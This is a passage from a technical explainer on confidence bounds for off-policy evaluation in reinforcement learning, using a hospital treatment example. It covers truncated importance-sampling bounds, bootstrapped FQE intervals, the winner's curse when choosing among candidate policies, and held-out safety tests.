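This version divides b by roughly n instead of √n, which helps when there are many records. But b includes a product of ratios over all the decisions in an episode, so it can still be far larger than n.

Thomas and colleagues get rid of b by cutting off the largest values. They choose a threshold c and replace each Xᵢ with Yᵢ = min(Xᵢ, c). Reducing some of the values can only reduce their average, so the expected value of Y is at most V, and any lower bound on it is also a lower bound on V. Every Yᵢ lies between 0 and c, so the empirical Bernstein inequality applies with c in place of b:

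V ≥ Ȳ − √(2s_Y² ln(2/δ) / n) − 7c ln(2/δ) / (3(n − 1))

where Ȳ and s_Y² are the average and sample variance of the truncated values. This is the clipping described earlier, but with the worst outcome at zero it can only make a policy look worse.

For the same reason, the bound holds even without the minimum condition for overlap. If the target policy takes actions that never occur in the records, importance sampling leaves out the returns that would follow. Those returns are never negative, so the estimate errs on the safe side by being too low. An analyst can also run the formula backwards to compute the confidence that the policy reaches a required value.

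Thomas and colleagues compared the bounds on 100,000 episodes of a simplified mountain-car task, in which an underpowered car must rock back and forth to climb a hill. The average weighted return was 0.191.

| Method | What the margin depends on | 95% lower bound |
|---|---|---|
| Truncated bound | The threshold c | 0.154 |
| Anderson's inequality | The largest value observed, about 316 | 0.055 |
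| Empirical Bernstein | The largest value possible, divided by about n | −129,703 |
| Hoeffding | The largest value possible, divided by √n | −5,831,000 |

All four lower bounds are valid, but only two are useful, because the value was already known to be at least 0. The largest possible weighted return was over a billion. The paper gives about 2.5 billion, but the last two bounds correspond to about 1.5 billion. Anderson's inequality does not depend on the largest possible return because it uses the whole distribution of observed values. However, it tends to be looser than empirical Bernstein when there are no extreme values, and it requires all records to come from one behaviour policy.

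### Choosing the threshold

The threshold c is a hyperparameter of the bound. If it is too low, truncation removes much of the average, and if it is too high, the last term of the formula becomes large. In the mountain-car test the best threshold was about 100, where the last term lowers the bound by only about 0.009. Setting c to the largest possible value reproduces the empirical Bernstein result of −129,703.

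The proof requires c to be independent of the records used to compute the bound. Reporting the highest of a hundred bounds, each computed from the same records with a different c, could raise the error rate above 5%, just as testing several policies does.

Thomas and colleagues therefore set aside 5% of the records, a share they chose after preliminary experiments. They use the average and variance of those records to predict the bound at each threshold c, choose the threshold with the highest predicted bound, and compute the actual bound on the remaining 95%. A poor choice of c loosens the bound but leaves it valid. Poor settings for FQE are riskier because they can shift the whole interval away from the true value.

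In the three-decision example, the hospital has too few records for a valid lower bound to be useful. It has 1,000 records, and a matching record has a weight of 1,000. If survival counts as 1 and death as 0, the truncated bound stays below zero at every threshold unless at least 21 matching patients survived, and the expected number is less than one. For the bound to exceed a standard of 50% about half the time when the policy's true survival rate is 60%, the hospital would need over 600,000 records.

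### The t-interval and the bootstrap

Student's t-interval needs far fewer records because it assumes that the average of the weighted returns is approximately normal. Its lower bound is

X̄ − t · s / √n

where t is about 1.645 for a 95% bound with many records. The policy with 60% survival would now need about 160,000 records instead of 600,000. The assumption becomes accurate as records accumulate, but nothing in the formula indicates how many are enough.

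Bootstrapping estimates the variation from the records themselves. The analyst draws n records at random with replacement, so some appear more than once and others not at all, and recomputes the estimate. After perhaps 2,000 repetitions, the 5th percentile of the results serves as a lower bound. A refinement called BCa (bias-corrected and accelerated) adjusts the percentile for bias and skew.

In their policy-improvement paper, Thomas and colleagues tested three lower bounds on numbers drawn from a gamma distribution, which has a long upper tail. They repeated the test 100,000 times for sample sizes from 20 to 2,000. The truncated bound was never wrong. The t-bound's error rate was below 5% in small samples and approached 5% in larger ones, while BCa's stayed near 5% throughout.

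They chose this distribution because its tail resembles that of weighted returns, but the resemblance is weak. The largest of 100,000 draws from it would typically be about seven times the mean, whereas the largest weighted return in the mountain-car data was more than 1,600 times the mean. The test also covered only lower bounds, which a long upper tail affects much less than upper bounds. If a sample misses the rare large values, both its average and its standard deviation are too small, so an upper bound comes out too low. If the sample includes one, the average is too high, but the larger standard deviation keeps the lower bound down.

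Thomas and colleagues call algorithms that use t-bounds or BCa "semi-safe", meaning that they would be safe if they did not rely on a false but reasonable assumption. They point out that medical researchers routinely rely on BCa, and that the assumption that the average is normally distributed may matter less than the assumption that the environment stays the same. *Bootstrapping with Models* adds that bootstrapping can require ten times less data than Hoeffding-type bounds. These arguments are good when many records contribute to the estimate, but they fail when almost none do.

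### How a harmful policy can pass

Suppose the hospital in the three-decision example instead scores each death as 1 and each survival as 0. It will deploy a policy if the 95% upper bound on the policy's mortality is below the clinicians' 50%. The target policy's true mortality is 60%, so ten more patients in every hundred would die under it than under the clinicians.

A record affects the estimate only if it matches the target policy at all three decisions and the patient died. About 55% of data sets contain no such record, the same share that had no matching survivors when the survival rate was 60%. In those data sets every weighted outcome is zero, so the estimated mortality, its standard error and the t-interval's upper bound are all zero, and the policy passes with the best possible score. An ordinary bootstrap gives the same result, because resampling zeros produces only zeros.

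The other 45% of data sets contain at least one matching death. With exactly one, the estimate is 100% and the upper bound is about 265%, well above the true value. The nominal 95% bound therefore covers the true value in about 45% of data sets, and the harmful policy passes in the other 55%. A better policy, with 40% mortality, would pass in 67%, so the test hardly distinguishes between them.

An attentive analyst would catch some of these cases. In 37% of data sets, no record matches, and the average weight is 0 instead of about 1. In another 15%, exactly one record matches and that patient survived. The average weight is then exactly 1, as it should be, but the estimated mortality is still 0% with no apparent uncertainty, and the only sign of a problem is the effective sample size of 1.

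Hoeffding's inequality avoids the error. When there are no matching deaths, its upper bound on mortality is

0 + 1,000 × √(ln 20 / 2,000) ≈ 38.7

or 3,870%. This is valid and useless. A sharper method would not rescue the hospital either. An exact binomial calculation, which uses the fact that each record either is a matching death or is not, still gives an upper bound of about 300%. There would have to be about 6,000 records without a single matching death before that bound fell below 50%.

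The t-interval gradually becomes more reliable as the number of records grows. The table shows the results for the policy with 60% mortality, with the chance of a match unchanged.

| Records | Chance of no matching death | Coverage of the nominal 95% upper bound | Harmful policy passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 55% | 45% | 55% |
| 3,000 | 17% | 83% | 17% |
| 10,000 | 0.2% | 85% | 6% |
| 100,000 | practically 0% | 93% | 0.3% |

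With 10,000 records, the zero estimates almost disappear, but the bound still fails at three times its stated rate. The records contain only six matching deaths on average, and when they contain three, the estimate and its standard error are both too small.

Scoring survival instead reverses the error. The same policy has a true survival rate of 40%, and the hospital now requires a lower bound above 50%. With 1,000 records, 67% of data sets contain no matching survivor, so the estimate and the lower bound are both 0%, which is wrong but safe. The t-bound exceeds the true rate only if the data set contains at least four matching survivors, and fewer than 0.1% do. The harmful policy therefore almost never passes, although the patients, the policy and the formula are the same. A good policy with a true survival rate of 60% also rarely passes, doing so in about 0.3% of data sets.

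The difference depends on which outcome zero represents. When matching records are rare, importance sampling usually gives an estimate that is too close to zero. This makes a policy look bad if zero is the worst possible outcome and excellent if it is the best. The scoring used earlier, with +100 for survival and −100 for death, puts zero in the middle. The policy with 60% mortality has a value of −20, but its lower bound is 0 in the 37% of data sets without a match.

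*Bootstrapping with Models* reports the same problem in experiments. In its version of the mountain-car task, each step has a reward of −1, so zero is better than any return the car can achieve. Bootstrapped importance sampling gave overconfident bounds until the returns were rescaled to between 0 and 1. A hospital that wants an upper limit on mortality should therefore compute a lower bound on survival and subtract it from 100%. In the three-decision example, this would usually give a limit of 100%, which at least shows the lack of evidence.

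### Intervals from FQE and fitted models

FQE's standard error has no simple formula when the regression is a neural network, so analysts often estimate it by bootstrapping. They resample the records, rerun FQE on each new data set, and measure the spread of the results. They can do the same with a fitted model of patients' responses.

The accuracy of a bootstrap confidence interval depends on what is resampled. *Statistical Bootstrapping for Uncertainty Estimation in Off-Policy Evaluation* (Kostrikov and Nachum, 2020) resamples individual steps as if they were independent. *Bootstrapping Fitted Q-Evaluation for Off-Policy Inference* (Hao, Ji and colleagues, 2021) resamples whole episodes instead, because the steps of one episode depend on each other. It compares both methods with the true distribution of FQE's errors in a small grid world with a cliff. Resampling episodes reproduced that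 distribution closely, while resampling steps gave an irregular and incorrect one. For a hospital, this means resampling patients rather than treatment decisions.

Bootstrapping also gives an interval for the difference in value between two policies. Estimates from the same patients tend to share some errors, and evaluating both policies on every resample accounts for this. Hao and colleagues recommend reporting such correlations between estimates to physicians comparing treatment policies.

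Kostrikov and Nachum prove that coverage approaches the nominal level as the number of records grows, but warn that it will generally be too low with any finite number. With a single record, every resample is identical and the interval shrinks to a point. Their proof also requires more than the minimum overlap condition, because every combination of situation and action that the target policy would reach must have at least some fixed positive probability of appearing in the records. They acknowledge that this almost never holds when situations are described by continuous measurements such as blood pressure.

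They suggest two remedies. The first is to regularise the model, which pulls its predictions towards a default where records are scarce. This makes the bootstrap reliable again for the regularised estimate, but that estimate is biased. The second is to add two copies of every record, one with a higher reward and one with a lower reward, so that the resamples vary more. This generally makes the intervals too wide, and the user must also choose the amount of noise.

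#### Sampling error and a wrong function class

Let V̂ be the estimate from the hospital's records and V∞ the value that the same method would reach with unlimited records. The error has two parts:

V̂ − V = (V̂ − V∞) + (V∞ − V)

Bootstrapping measures the first part, the sampling error. The second part, V∞ − V, is zero only if the function class can represent the true function. Bootstrapping fits the same regression, with the same limitations, to every resample, so the spread of the results contains no information about this second part.

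Suppose half of a hospital's patients are mild cases and half are critical. Of the mild patients, 90% survive with or without treatment. Of the critical patients, 60% survive with treatment and 10% without it. Doctors treat half of the mild patients and 99% of the critical ones, so about 75% of all patients survive. Under a policy of never treating anyone, 50% would survive.

An analyst evaluates that policy with a regression that includes severity and treatment but assumes treatment has the same effect on everyone. Nearly all untreated patients in the records are mild cases, so the regression estimates the effect of treatment at about 2 percentage points. With 1,000 records, the estimated survival rate under the policy is about 73%, with a bootstrap interval of roughly 5 points either side. With 100,000 records, the interval shrinks to half a point either side. Both intervals miss the true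 rate of 50%, and coverage is practically zero.

A regression with a separate average for each combination of severity and treatment would remove this bias. But with 1,000 records, its prediction for untreated critical patients would depend on about five people. If all five died, which would happen about 59% of the time, bootstrapping would show no uncertainty about that group.

Hao and colleagues prove that bootstrapped FQE has the right coverage in large samples if the regression is linear in the features the analyst chose and the function class satisfies policy completeness. Policy completeness means that, for any function in the class, the class can also exactly represent the regression target FQE computes from it. This is a stronger condition than containing the true Q, which is not enough by itself. Under these conditions, no unbiased estimator can have a smaller large-sample variance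 than FQE, so the intervals are about as narrow as they can be.

*Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025) gives an interval with a guarantee for finite samples, based on minimising the Bellman error. Its half-width is proportional to

V_max / (1 − γ) × √(C / n)

leaving out a logarithmic factor. V_max is the largest possible value and C measures how poorly the records cover the target policy. The interval is valid under the same kind of completeness condition. It also requires the analyst to know C, which depends on where the new policy would take patients.

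*Bootstrapping with Models* separates two sources of bias in fitted models. The first is missing data. When the records lack an action, the modeller has to assume its outcome, and a pessimistic assumption keeps this bias from raising the lower bound. In the mountain-car experiment, the model assumed that an untried action left the car where it was. The second source is a wrong model class, which is harder to deal with because its bias can go in either direction and remains however many records there are. The paper derives a limit on this bias, but the limit is too loose to subtract from the bound in practice. It recommends checking the model's prediction error on held-out records, weighted towards what the target policy would do, though this check again depends on the few records with large weights.

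### Measured coverage

Researchers measure coverage by generating many data sets from an environment where they know the policy's true value and counting how often the confidence interval contains it. The experiments below use correctly recorded data and policies fixed in advance, so they do not measure errors from faulty records or from choosing among many policies.

*Bootstrapping with Models* computed 95% lower bounds for 400 data sets in the mountain-car task and 100 in a task where a moving point has to avoid cliffs. It bootstrapped a fitted model and the weighted doubly robust estimator, with 2,000 resamples each. The error rates were generally close to the permitted 5% or lower, but could exceed it with only two recorded episodes. Both methods gave tighter bounds than bootstrapped importance sampling in most conditions.

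The cliff experiment also included a deliberately unsuitable model class. The fitted model's lower bound settled at a value that was too low, so the error was on the safe side. The direction of the error depended on this particular task, and according to the paper, the bias could equally have made the bound too high.

*Bootstrapping with Models* argues that the weighted doubly robust estimator's bias towards the behaviour policy's value is harmless for a hospital that only wants to know whether the new policy beats current practice. If the new policy is worse, the bias moves its estimate up towards the doctors' value but not beyond it. This is true of the average estimate, but the estimate from a single data set can be well above the doctors' value. With plain weighted importance sampling, for instance, if only one patient's treatment matches the new policy and that patient survived, the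 estimated survival rate is 100%. The argument works only if the confidence interval also reflects this variation.

In *Model-based Bootstrap for Offline Policy Evaluation in Tabular Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) fit a model of how the world responds to each action, use it to generate new data sets under the behaviour policy, and evaluate the target policy on each one. Their method can use fragments of episodes as well as complete ones. They compare it with resampling whole episodes and with resampling single steps, in a grid world where the agent loses 1 point for each step and 50 for falling off a cliff. The table gives the coverage of nominal 95% intervals when the target and behaviour policies differ, with the average width in brackets.

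| Recorded episodes | Whole episodes resampled | Single steps resampled | New episodes from the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 93% (944) | 99% (2,370) | 72% (687) |
| 100 | 99% (67) | 100% (264) | 86% (96) |
| 200 | 94% (5.6) | 90% (5.5) | 88% (5.6) |
| 500 | 93% (3.5) | 95% (3.5) | 95% (3.5) |
| 1,000 | 94% (2.5) | 95% (2.5) | 94% (2.5) |

With 50 episodes, the model-based interval missed the true value in 28% of data sets, and at a nominal 75% its coverage was only 37%. This is probably because a model fitted to a few episodes cannot generate events missing from those episodes, which is also how the mortality bound failed. The other two methods had better coverage, but their intervals averaged hundreds or thousands of points wide, too wide to support a decision. By 500 episodes, all three methods worked well. A table can describe this small world completely, so the wrong-class problem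 does not arise.

Wang and colleagues describe their intervals as more efficient, and the results in a second, simpler environment support this. With 100 episodes, the model-based intervals had 93% coverage and an average width of 1.36, compared with 92% and 1.53 for resampling whole episodes. In the cliff world with 50 episodes, the model-based intervals were narrower but had lower coverage. Each figure comes from 100 repetitions, so a difference between 93% and 95% means little, but 72% is clearly too low.

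Mandyam, Meng and colleagues (2025), in *PERRY*, looked at records supplemented with synthetic patients from a generative model. Simply adding the synthetic episodes to the real ones makes a data set look larger without making it more informative. Their alternative, DR-PPI, uses the synthetic episodes for a first estimate and the real ones to correct it:

1. Divide the real records into two halves and fit a generative model to one half.
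2. Simulate the target policy in the model and average the returns.
3. For each real record in the other half, take the importance-weighted return and subtract the average simulated return from the same starting situation.
4. Add the average of these differences to the simulated value.
5. Swap the halves, repeat the process and average the two results.

The interval then comes from a normal approximation. If the model is wrong, the correction removes its bias on average, so the interval is valid in large samples. But the correction also brings back the variance of the weights, as it does in the doubly robust estimator.

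DR-PPI was tested on an inventory problem, a sepsis simulator, a simulated running robot and MIMIC-IV records of patients who received potassium. The hospital test used records of patients on lower doses as the behaviour data and took the average outcome of patients on higher doses as the true value. The table gives DR-PPI's coverage over repeated runs and compares the widths of three intervals from a single run.

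| Test | True value | DR-PPI coverage | DR-PPI width | Bootstrapped importance sampling, width | Synthetic records simply added, width |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inventory | −428.5 | 96% | 1,918 | 1,982 | 50 (missed) |
| Sepsis simulator | −0.56 | 96% | 1.19 | 1.48 | 0.007 (missed) |
| Running robot | 1,976 | 96% | 282 | 272 | 142 (missed) |
| MIMIC-IV | 0.746 | 98% | 1.19 | 1.09 | 0.007 (missed) |

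The intervals from adding synthetic records look by far the most decisive, but all four are wrong. The analyst can generate as many synthetic patients as they want, which pushes the apparent sampling error towards zero but does not reduce the generative model's errors. A doubly robust estimate from the real records alone had the opposite problem on MIMIC-IV, with an interval about 10²² wide.

DR-PPI's intervals were valid in these tests but often too wide to help much. If survival counts as +1 and death as −1, as in Tang and Wiens's experiments with a sepsis simulator, a width of 1.19 spans about 60 percentage points of survival. The coverage figures are also imprecise because they come from 50 runs, or 25 for the robot. If 48 of 50 intervals contained the true value, the true coverage could plausibly be between about 86% and 99.5%. In practice the method also clips large weights, which introduces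 a bias that its theory does not account for.

Mandyam and colleagues propose a second method, CP-Gen, for patients who share a starting condition. It uses conformal prediction, which sets the width of an interval from the errors a model made on held-out cases. Here the errors are the differences between real and simulated returns, reweighted towards the target policy. Patients rarely start in exactly the same condition, so the method pools similar ones, and the guarantee weakens as the pool broadens. Its measured coverage was 98% for inventory, 94% on MIMIC-IV and 92% for both the sepsis simulator and the robot.

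The paper recommends using whichever interval is narrower, bootstrapped importance sampling or DR-PPI, because both are valid. But choosing this way weakens the guarantee. If each interval misses in 5% of data sets, the narrower one can miss in up to 10%, and an interval is sometimes narrow because the sample happened to lack the rare large weights. The paper leaves a more rigorous rule to future work. Until one exists, a hospital should choose the method before seeing either interval.

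The studies by Wang and Mandyam both measure two-sided coverage, but a deployment decision depends only on the interval's lower end. Wang and colleagues' interval missed the true value in 28% of data sets, but their coverage figures don't separate intervals that were too high, which would let bad policies through, from those that were too low, which would hold back good ones.

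## Choosing among many candidates and testing for safety

A 95% bound applies to a policy chosen before anyone looks at the records. Hospitals more often estimate the value of many candidate policies and then look closely at the one with the highest estimate. That estimate is usually too high, even if every candidate's estimate is unbiased. This effect, called the winner's curse, occurs because the top candidate tends to rank first partly because it is good and partly because the error in its estimate is favourable.

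### How large the overestimate is

Suppose a hospital has 20 candidate policies, and 50% of patients would survive under each of them, the same as under the doctors. Each estimate of a policy's survival rate has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.05. The largest of 20 such errors averages 1.87 standard deviations above zero, so the highest estimate averages 0.50 + 1.87 × 0.05 ≈ 0.59.

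A 5% test of whether a candidate beats 0.50 has a pass mark of 0.50 + 1.64 × 0.05 ≈ 0.58, which is below the winning candidate's average estimate. Each candidate has a 95% chance of failing, as intended, but the chance that at least one of the 20 passes is 1 − 0.95^20 ≈ 64%.

| Candidates, all with a true value of 0.50 | Average of the highest estimate | Chance that at least one passes |
|---|---|---|
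| 1 | 0.50 | 5% |
| 5 | 0.56 | 23% |
| 20 | 0.59 | 64% |
| 100 | 0.63 | 99% |

More records do not lower these chances of a false pass. With four times as many records, the average winning estimate among 20 candidates falls to 0.547, but the pass mark also falls, to 0.541, and the chance of a false pass is still 64%.

*Valuing Winners* (2026) separates this overestimate from regret, the loss caused by picking the wrong candidate. In the example, the winner's estimate is about 0.09 too high, but the hospital loses nothing by picking it because all the candidates are equally good. Regret depends only on which candidate the hospital picks, while a decision about safety also depends on the estimate.

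The 64% assumes independent errors, but estimates from the same records usually share some of their error. Two policies that agree on most treatments match mostly the same patients, so an unusual number of survivors among those patients raises both estimates. If any two errors have correlation r, each error behaves like the sum of a part common to all candidates and a part of its own. Only the second part affects which candidate wins, and the average winning estimate becomes

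0.50 + 0.05 × 1.87 × √(1 − r)

| Correlation between errors | Average of the highest of 20 estimates | Chance that at least one passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.59 | 64% |
| 0.5 | 0.57 | 34% |
| 0.9 | 0.53 | 14% |
| 1 | 0.50 | 5% |

Correlation between the estimates reduces the problem, but even at a correlation of 0.9 the error rate is almost three times the stated rate. The error they share also remains. If the records contain unusually resilient patients, all 20 estimates will be too high, and comparing the candidates with each other will not reveal this.

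### When searching makes the policy worse

In the example, selection only inflated the estimate. *Hyperparameter Optimization Can Even Be Harmful in Off-Policy Learning* (Saito and Nomura, 2024) shows that selection can also lead to a worse policy than the one already in use.

Saito and Nomura simulated a problem with a single decision, ten possible actions and a reward of 0 or 1. They trained policies on 1,000 records and estimated the policies' values by importance sampling on another 1,000. They used a search program called TPE (tree-structured Parzen estimator) to try 1,000 combinations of hyperparameters, with each choice based on the results so far. The search started from the behaviour policy and replaced it only when another policy had a higher estimate. They ran this 25 times for each of three behaviour policies, which ranged from random choice to nearly optimal.

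The highest estimate rose throughout the search in all three cases. When the behaviour policy was random, the true value of the selected policy also improved. When it was moderately good, the true value hardly changed. When it was nearly optimal, the search ended with a policy significantly worse than the behaviour policy, although the estimates, which are all a hospital would see, showed a substantial improvement.

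Part of the explanation is a short proof. Let θ* be the candidate with the highest true value V and θ̂ the one with the highest estimate V̂. If the estimates are unbiased, then on average over data sets

E[V̂(θ̂)] ≥ V(θ*) ≥ E[V(θ̂)]

The first inequality holds because θ̂ has at least as high an estimate as θ* in every data set, and the estimate for θ* is right on average. The second holds because no candidate is truly better than θ*. On average, the winner's estimate is therefore at least as high as the best candidate's true value, which is at least as high as the winner's true value.

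The size of the loss depends on how the errors are distributed. Saito and Nomura show that a search does badly when it finds many candidates with large overestimates. TPE found more of these than random search because it concentrates on candidates similar to those with high estimates so far. It reached higher estimates than random search, but when the behaviour policy was nearly optimal, it chose a worse policy.

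A hospital would face this problem if its worst candidate policies had the least certain estimates. Suppose 50% of patients survive under the doctors' current practice. One candidate has a true survival rate of 55%, and its estimate has a standard error of 2 points because the policy stays close to that practice. Another 19 candidates each have a true rate of 45%, and their estimates have independent errors with a standard error of 10 points. One of these 19 would have the highest estimate in about 95% of data sets.

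Saito and Nomura's first correction is to search for the highest lower confidence bound instead of the highest estimate. In the hospital example, using 95% bounds raises the chance of picking the good candidate from about 5% to about 80%. In most of the data sets where the hospital misses the good candidate, it picks a worse policy whose bound is above 50%. The chosen policy's lower bound is therefore still above its true value far more than 5% of the time.

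The second correction mixes each candidate with the behaviour policy. The behaviour policy's share grows if significance tests show that most candidates so far are worse than it, and shrinks if they are better. When the behaviour policy was nearly optimal, the two corrections together kept the result from falling significantly below it. The lower bound improved the result by 1.6% and the mixing by 23.6%, so most of the benefit came from staying close to a policy that was already good. When the behaviour policy was random, this caution slowed the search.

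This is good evidence that an unrestricted search can do harm, even with known action probabilities and only one decision. The evidence for the correction is narrower, because Saito and Nomura compared it only with the standard procedure, in one family of simulations and on data from a fashion retailer, where it also found a better policy. The correction gives no guarantee about the final policy, because the search uses the same validation records up to 1,000 times.

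### One candidate and one test

A safety test releases a policy only if its lower confidence bound reaches a required level. In *High Confidence Policy Improvement*, Thomas and colleagues protect this test from selection by using separate records for it:

1. The user sets the required level, such as the value of current practice, and a permitted error rate δ, such as 5%.
2. One fifth of the records go into a search set and four fifths into a test set.
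3. The algorithm finds a single candidate using only the search set.
4. It computes that candidate's lower bound once, using only the test set.
5. If the bound reaches the required level, the algorithm returns the policy. Otherwise it returns "no solution found".

The algorithm can consider any number of policies in step 3. For each one, it predicts the lower bound that a test set of the given size would produce. It then chooses the policy with the highest estimated value among those predicted to pass the test. If none are predicted to pass, it chooses the one with the highest predicted bound. *Beating the Winner's Curse via Inference-Aware Policy Optimization* (2025) develops a similar idea, choosing a policy partly by how statistically significant its improvement is likely to be in the later test.

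With few records, the search tends to find a policy that looks exceptional and then fails. Thomas and colleagues reduce this risk by allowing only mixtures of the initial policy and a new one. If the initial policy chooses a treatment 40% of the time and the new one may have at most half the weight, the mixture must choose that treatment between 20% and 70% of the time. They choose the weight by cross-validation within the search set.

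The guarantee is that the algorithm returns a policy whose true value is below the required level in at most a fraction δ of data sets. It does not mean that the returned policy is the best candidate, or that 95% of returned policies are good enough. In the calculation with 100 hospitals, the share of returned policies that were good enough was quite different from 95%.

The guarantee is exact only with the truncated bound and is approximate with the t-interval or the bootstrap. It requires the behaviour policy's probability for every recorded action. It also assumes that future patients will resemble past ones in their starting condition, their responses to treatment and how the hospital scores their outcomes. Finally, no choice about the candidate, even an informal one, may depend on the test set. The guarantee no longer holds if, for example, an analyst looks at the test results and then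 changes which patients to exclude.

The required level can also be wrong if it is estimated. In their experiments, Thomas and colleagues set it to an estimate of the initial policy's value and treated that estimate as exact. If the doctors' policy has a true value of 30 but is estimated at 27, a new policy worth 28 would satisfy the guarantee and still be worse than the doctors' policy. A bound on the difference between the two policies' values avoids this.

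In the mountain-car task, the algorithm could improve the policy with 900 episodes using the truncated bound, or with 400 using the mixtures. With 50 episodes and the truncated bound, it never returned a policy. The bootstrap could give approximate guarantees of improvement from as few as 50 episodes.

#### Why separate records do not rescue a biased model

Splitting the records works here because importance sampling gives an unbiased estimate for any policy chosen without the test set. Splitting is not guaranteed to work for FQE or a fitted model. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2026) found that 53 of 55 recent papers in one management journal evaluated their policies with a predictive model. Some justified this by training one model to choose the policy and a second, on different records, to evaluate it.

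Two models fitted to separate halves of the records can be wrong in the same way. If doctors almost never leave critical patients untreated, both halves contain few or no such patients, and the same kind of regression will probably extrapolate in the same direction from each half. A policy that scores well because the first model overestimates outcomes without treatment will then also score well under the second.

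Bastani and colleagues simulated assigning refugees to cities in a setting where no policy could raise employment above the level of random assignment, yet the usual model-based evaluation estimated gains of around 60%. Their theoretical examples show that the error can persist even if the original assignments were random and the model is accurate, stable and flexible enough to represent the truth. Regularisation adds bias where data are scarce, and the policy search can select policies that this bias makes look better than they are.

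The result does not show that the published refugee policies fail. Bastani and colleagues report that one of the original teams responded with estimates that do not rely on a predictive model, and that these estimates showed real gains.

### Testing several candidates

If the hospital tests only one candidate and it narrowly fails, the hospital never learns whether its second choice would have passed. The simplest way to test several is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted error rate by the number of candidates. With 20 candidates and a permitted error rate of 5%, each is tested at 0.25%. The chance of at least one false pass is then at most 20 × 0.25% = 5%, however the estimates are correlated, so the hospital can use all its records both to choose and to test.

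The Bonferroni correction is stricter than necessary when estimates are correlated. Simultaneous intervals use the measured correlations to find the smallest margin for which all the bounds hold at once in 95% of data sets. The table applies these methods to the candidate from earlier, which is now one of 20. Its estimate on the full records is 45, with a standard error of 7, and the doctors' value is 30.

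| Method | Margin, in standard errors of the full records | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|
| No correction, which is invalid after selection | 1.64 | 33.5 |
| One test on four fifths of the records | 1.84 | 32.1 |
| One test on half of the records | 2.33 | 28.7 |
| Simultaneous intervals, correlation 0.9 | 2.17 | 29.8 |
| Simultaneous intervals, correlation 0.5 | 2.65 | 26.5 |
| Bonferroni | 2.81 | 25.4 |

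The single test on four fifths of the records gives the highest valid bound, but the comparison favours it because the table uses the same estimate, 45, for the test set. If the candidate won partly by luck in the search set, its estimate in the test set will usually be lower. The single test also leaves only a fifth of the records for choosing the candidate.

Approximate intervals become less reliable at small error rates. A t-interval at a 0.25% error rate depends on the far tail of the distribution of estimates, where a normal approximation is least reliable when few records match. With the truncated bound, dividing the error rate by 20 increases the threshold-dependent term by about 80%.

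A hospital can also combine the approaches by using some of its records to pick a few candidates and the rest to test them all, with a correction for running several tests. *CSPI-MT* (2024) does this for policies that treat everyone above a cutoff. In its example, the cutoff with the highest expected improvement fails its test, but testing several cutoffs finds one that passes.

*Diverse Exploration for Fast and Safe Policy Improvement* (2018) tests several candidates on one test set but controls the false discovery rate, the expected share of wrong passes among all passes. This is a weaker guarantee. If ten policies pass and one is harmful, the share is only 10%, but a hospital could still deploy only the harmful one.

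#### Adding noise to the selection

Cho, Pop and colleagues (2025), in *SNPL*, use all the records for both choosing and testing without correcting for every candidate. The name stands for "safe noisy policy learning". Their method limits how much any single record can influence the choice:

1. Compute a lower bound for each candidate in turn, and add random noise to it.
2. Keep the candidate if the noisy bound exceeds a threshold that is also noisy, and stop when a set number have been kept.
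3. Recompute the bounds of the kept candidates without noise, at a slightly stricter error rate.
4. Return the candidate with the highest estimated value among those whose bounds still pass, or the current policy if none do.

The noise makes the selection ε-stable, which means that replacing one record can multiply the probability of any selection result by at most e^ε. The choice therefore cannot depend much on the errors in a particular data set, and a limited correction is enough. For n records and a permitted error rate α, the stricter rate is

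α′ = (α − δ) exp(−nε²/2 − ε √(n ln(2/δ) / 2))

where δ is now a small number that the analyst picks to make α′ as large as possible. Cho and colleagues use ε = 0.1/√n, which reduces a permitted error rate of 10% to about 8%. Their method then divides this among the kept candidates, about ten by their rule of thumb, instead of among all of them.

SNPL was tested on data from a randomised experiment at a technology company. The 2,949 candidate policies decided which users should receive text messages, and a policy passed if it did not reduce user retention or raise costs by more than 50%. With 12,000 records and bounds that hold for any sample size, SNPL returned a new policy in 99% of simulated data sets, compared with 34% for the best alternative. The alternatives were Bonferroni and single tests after three different splits of the data.

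The advantage disappeared when the differences between policies were larger relative to the noise. The table shows how often each method returned a new policy in one such simulation, with 1,000 records. No method returned a policy that broke the limits.

| Candidates | One test, a quarter of the records used for choosing | Bonferroni | SNPL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 47% | 63% | 19% |
| 1,000 | 51% | 54% | 23% |
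| 2,500 | 51% | 54% | 20% |

SNPL suits problems with many candidates, small effects and one decision per person. It requires known action probabilities that never fall below a fixed minimum, because that minimum limits how far one record can move an estimate. In the three-decision example, one matching survivor among 1,000 records changes the estimated survival rate by 100 percentage points. Noise large enough to hide that record's effect would also hide the differences between policies.

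### Revising a policy that failed

After "no solution found", the natural next step is to improve the policy and test it again, but the new result can mean very little if the hospital reuses the test records. Suppose ten test patients match the policy and six of them survived. The developer sees this and changes the treatment for patients like the four who died. Those four no longer match, so the weighted importance-sampling estimate rises from 60% to 100%, even though nobody knows how they would have fared under the new treatment.

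The damage is much smaller if the developer learns only that the policy failed. *Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse* (Feng, Pennello and colleagues, 2022) studies this kind of restricted feedback for medical prediction models. Four of the six authors worked at the US Food and Drug Administration, which was considering how to let manufacturers update their software. The paper's argument also applies to policies because it concerns only the sequence of tests.

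Suppose a hospital will test at most ten versions and stop at the first pass. If the developer learns only whether each version passed or failed, the tenth version can depend on the test records only through the fact that the first nine failed, so the developer could in principle have written down all ten versions beforehand. Dividing the 5% error rate by ten is therefore enough. Each version is tested at the 0.5% level, with a margin of 2.58 standard errors instead of 1.64.

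If testing continues after a pass, the next version can depend on the whole history of passes and failures. Ten rounds then allow up to 2^10 − 1 = 1,023 different versions, and a plain Bonferroni correction has to cover all of them. Feng and colleagues make the correction less strict by transferring an approved version's error allowance to later tests and by accounting for the similarity between successive versions. The transfer doesn't help a hospital whose first version keeps failing, because only an approval releases the allowance.

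Thomas and colleagues also describe Daedalus, a repeated version of their algorithm that collects new episodes with the policies it has accepted. It discards the test set after each accepted policy. The guarantee applies to each round separately, so k rounds can have a combined error rate of up to kδ. The paper gives 2δ for k rounds, which looks like a misprint.

They recommend a variant, Daedalus2, that keeps the old test records even though those records influence which policies it tries next. They argue that the effect is small and that the truncated bound is conservative enough to make up for it. In their experiments, at most 0.6% of the policies that passed or failed were wrongly declared safe.

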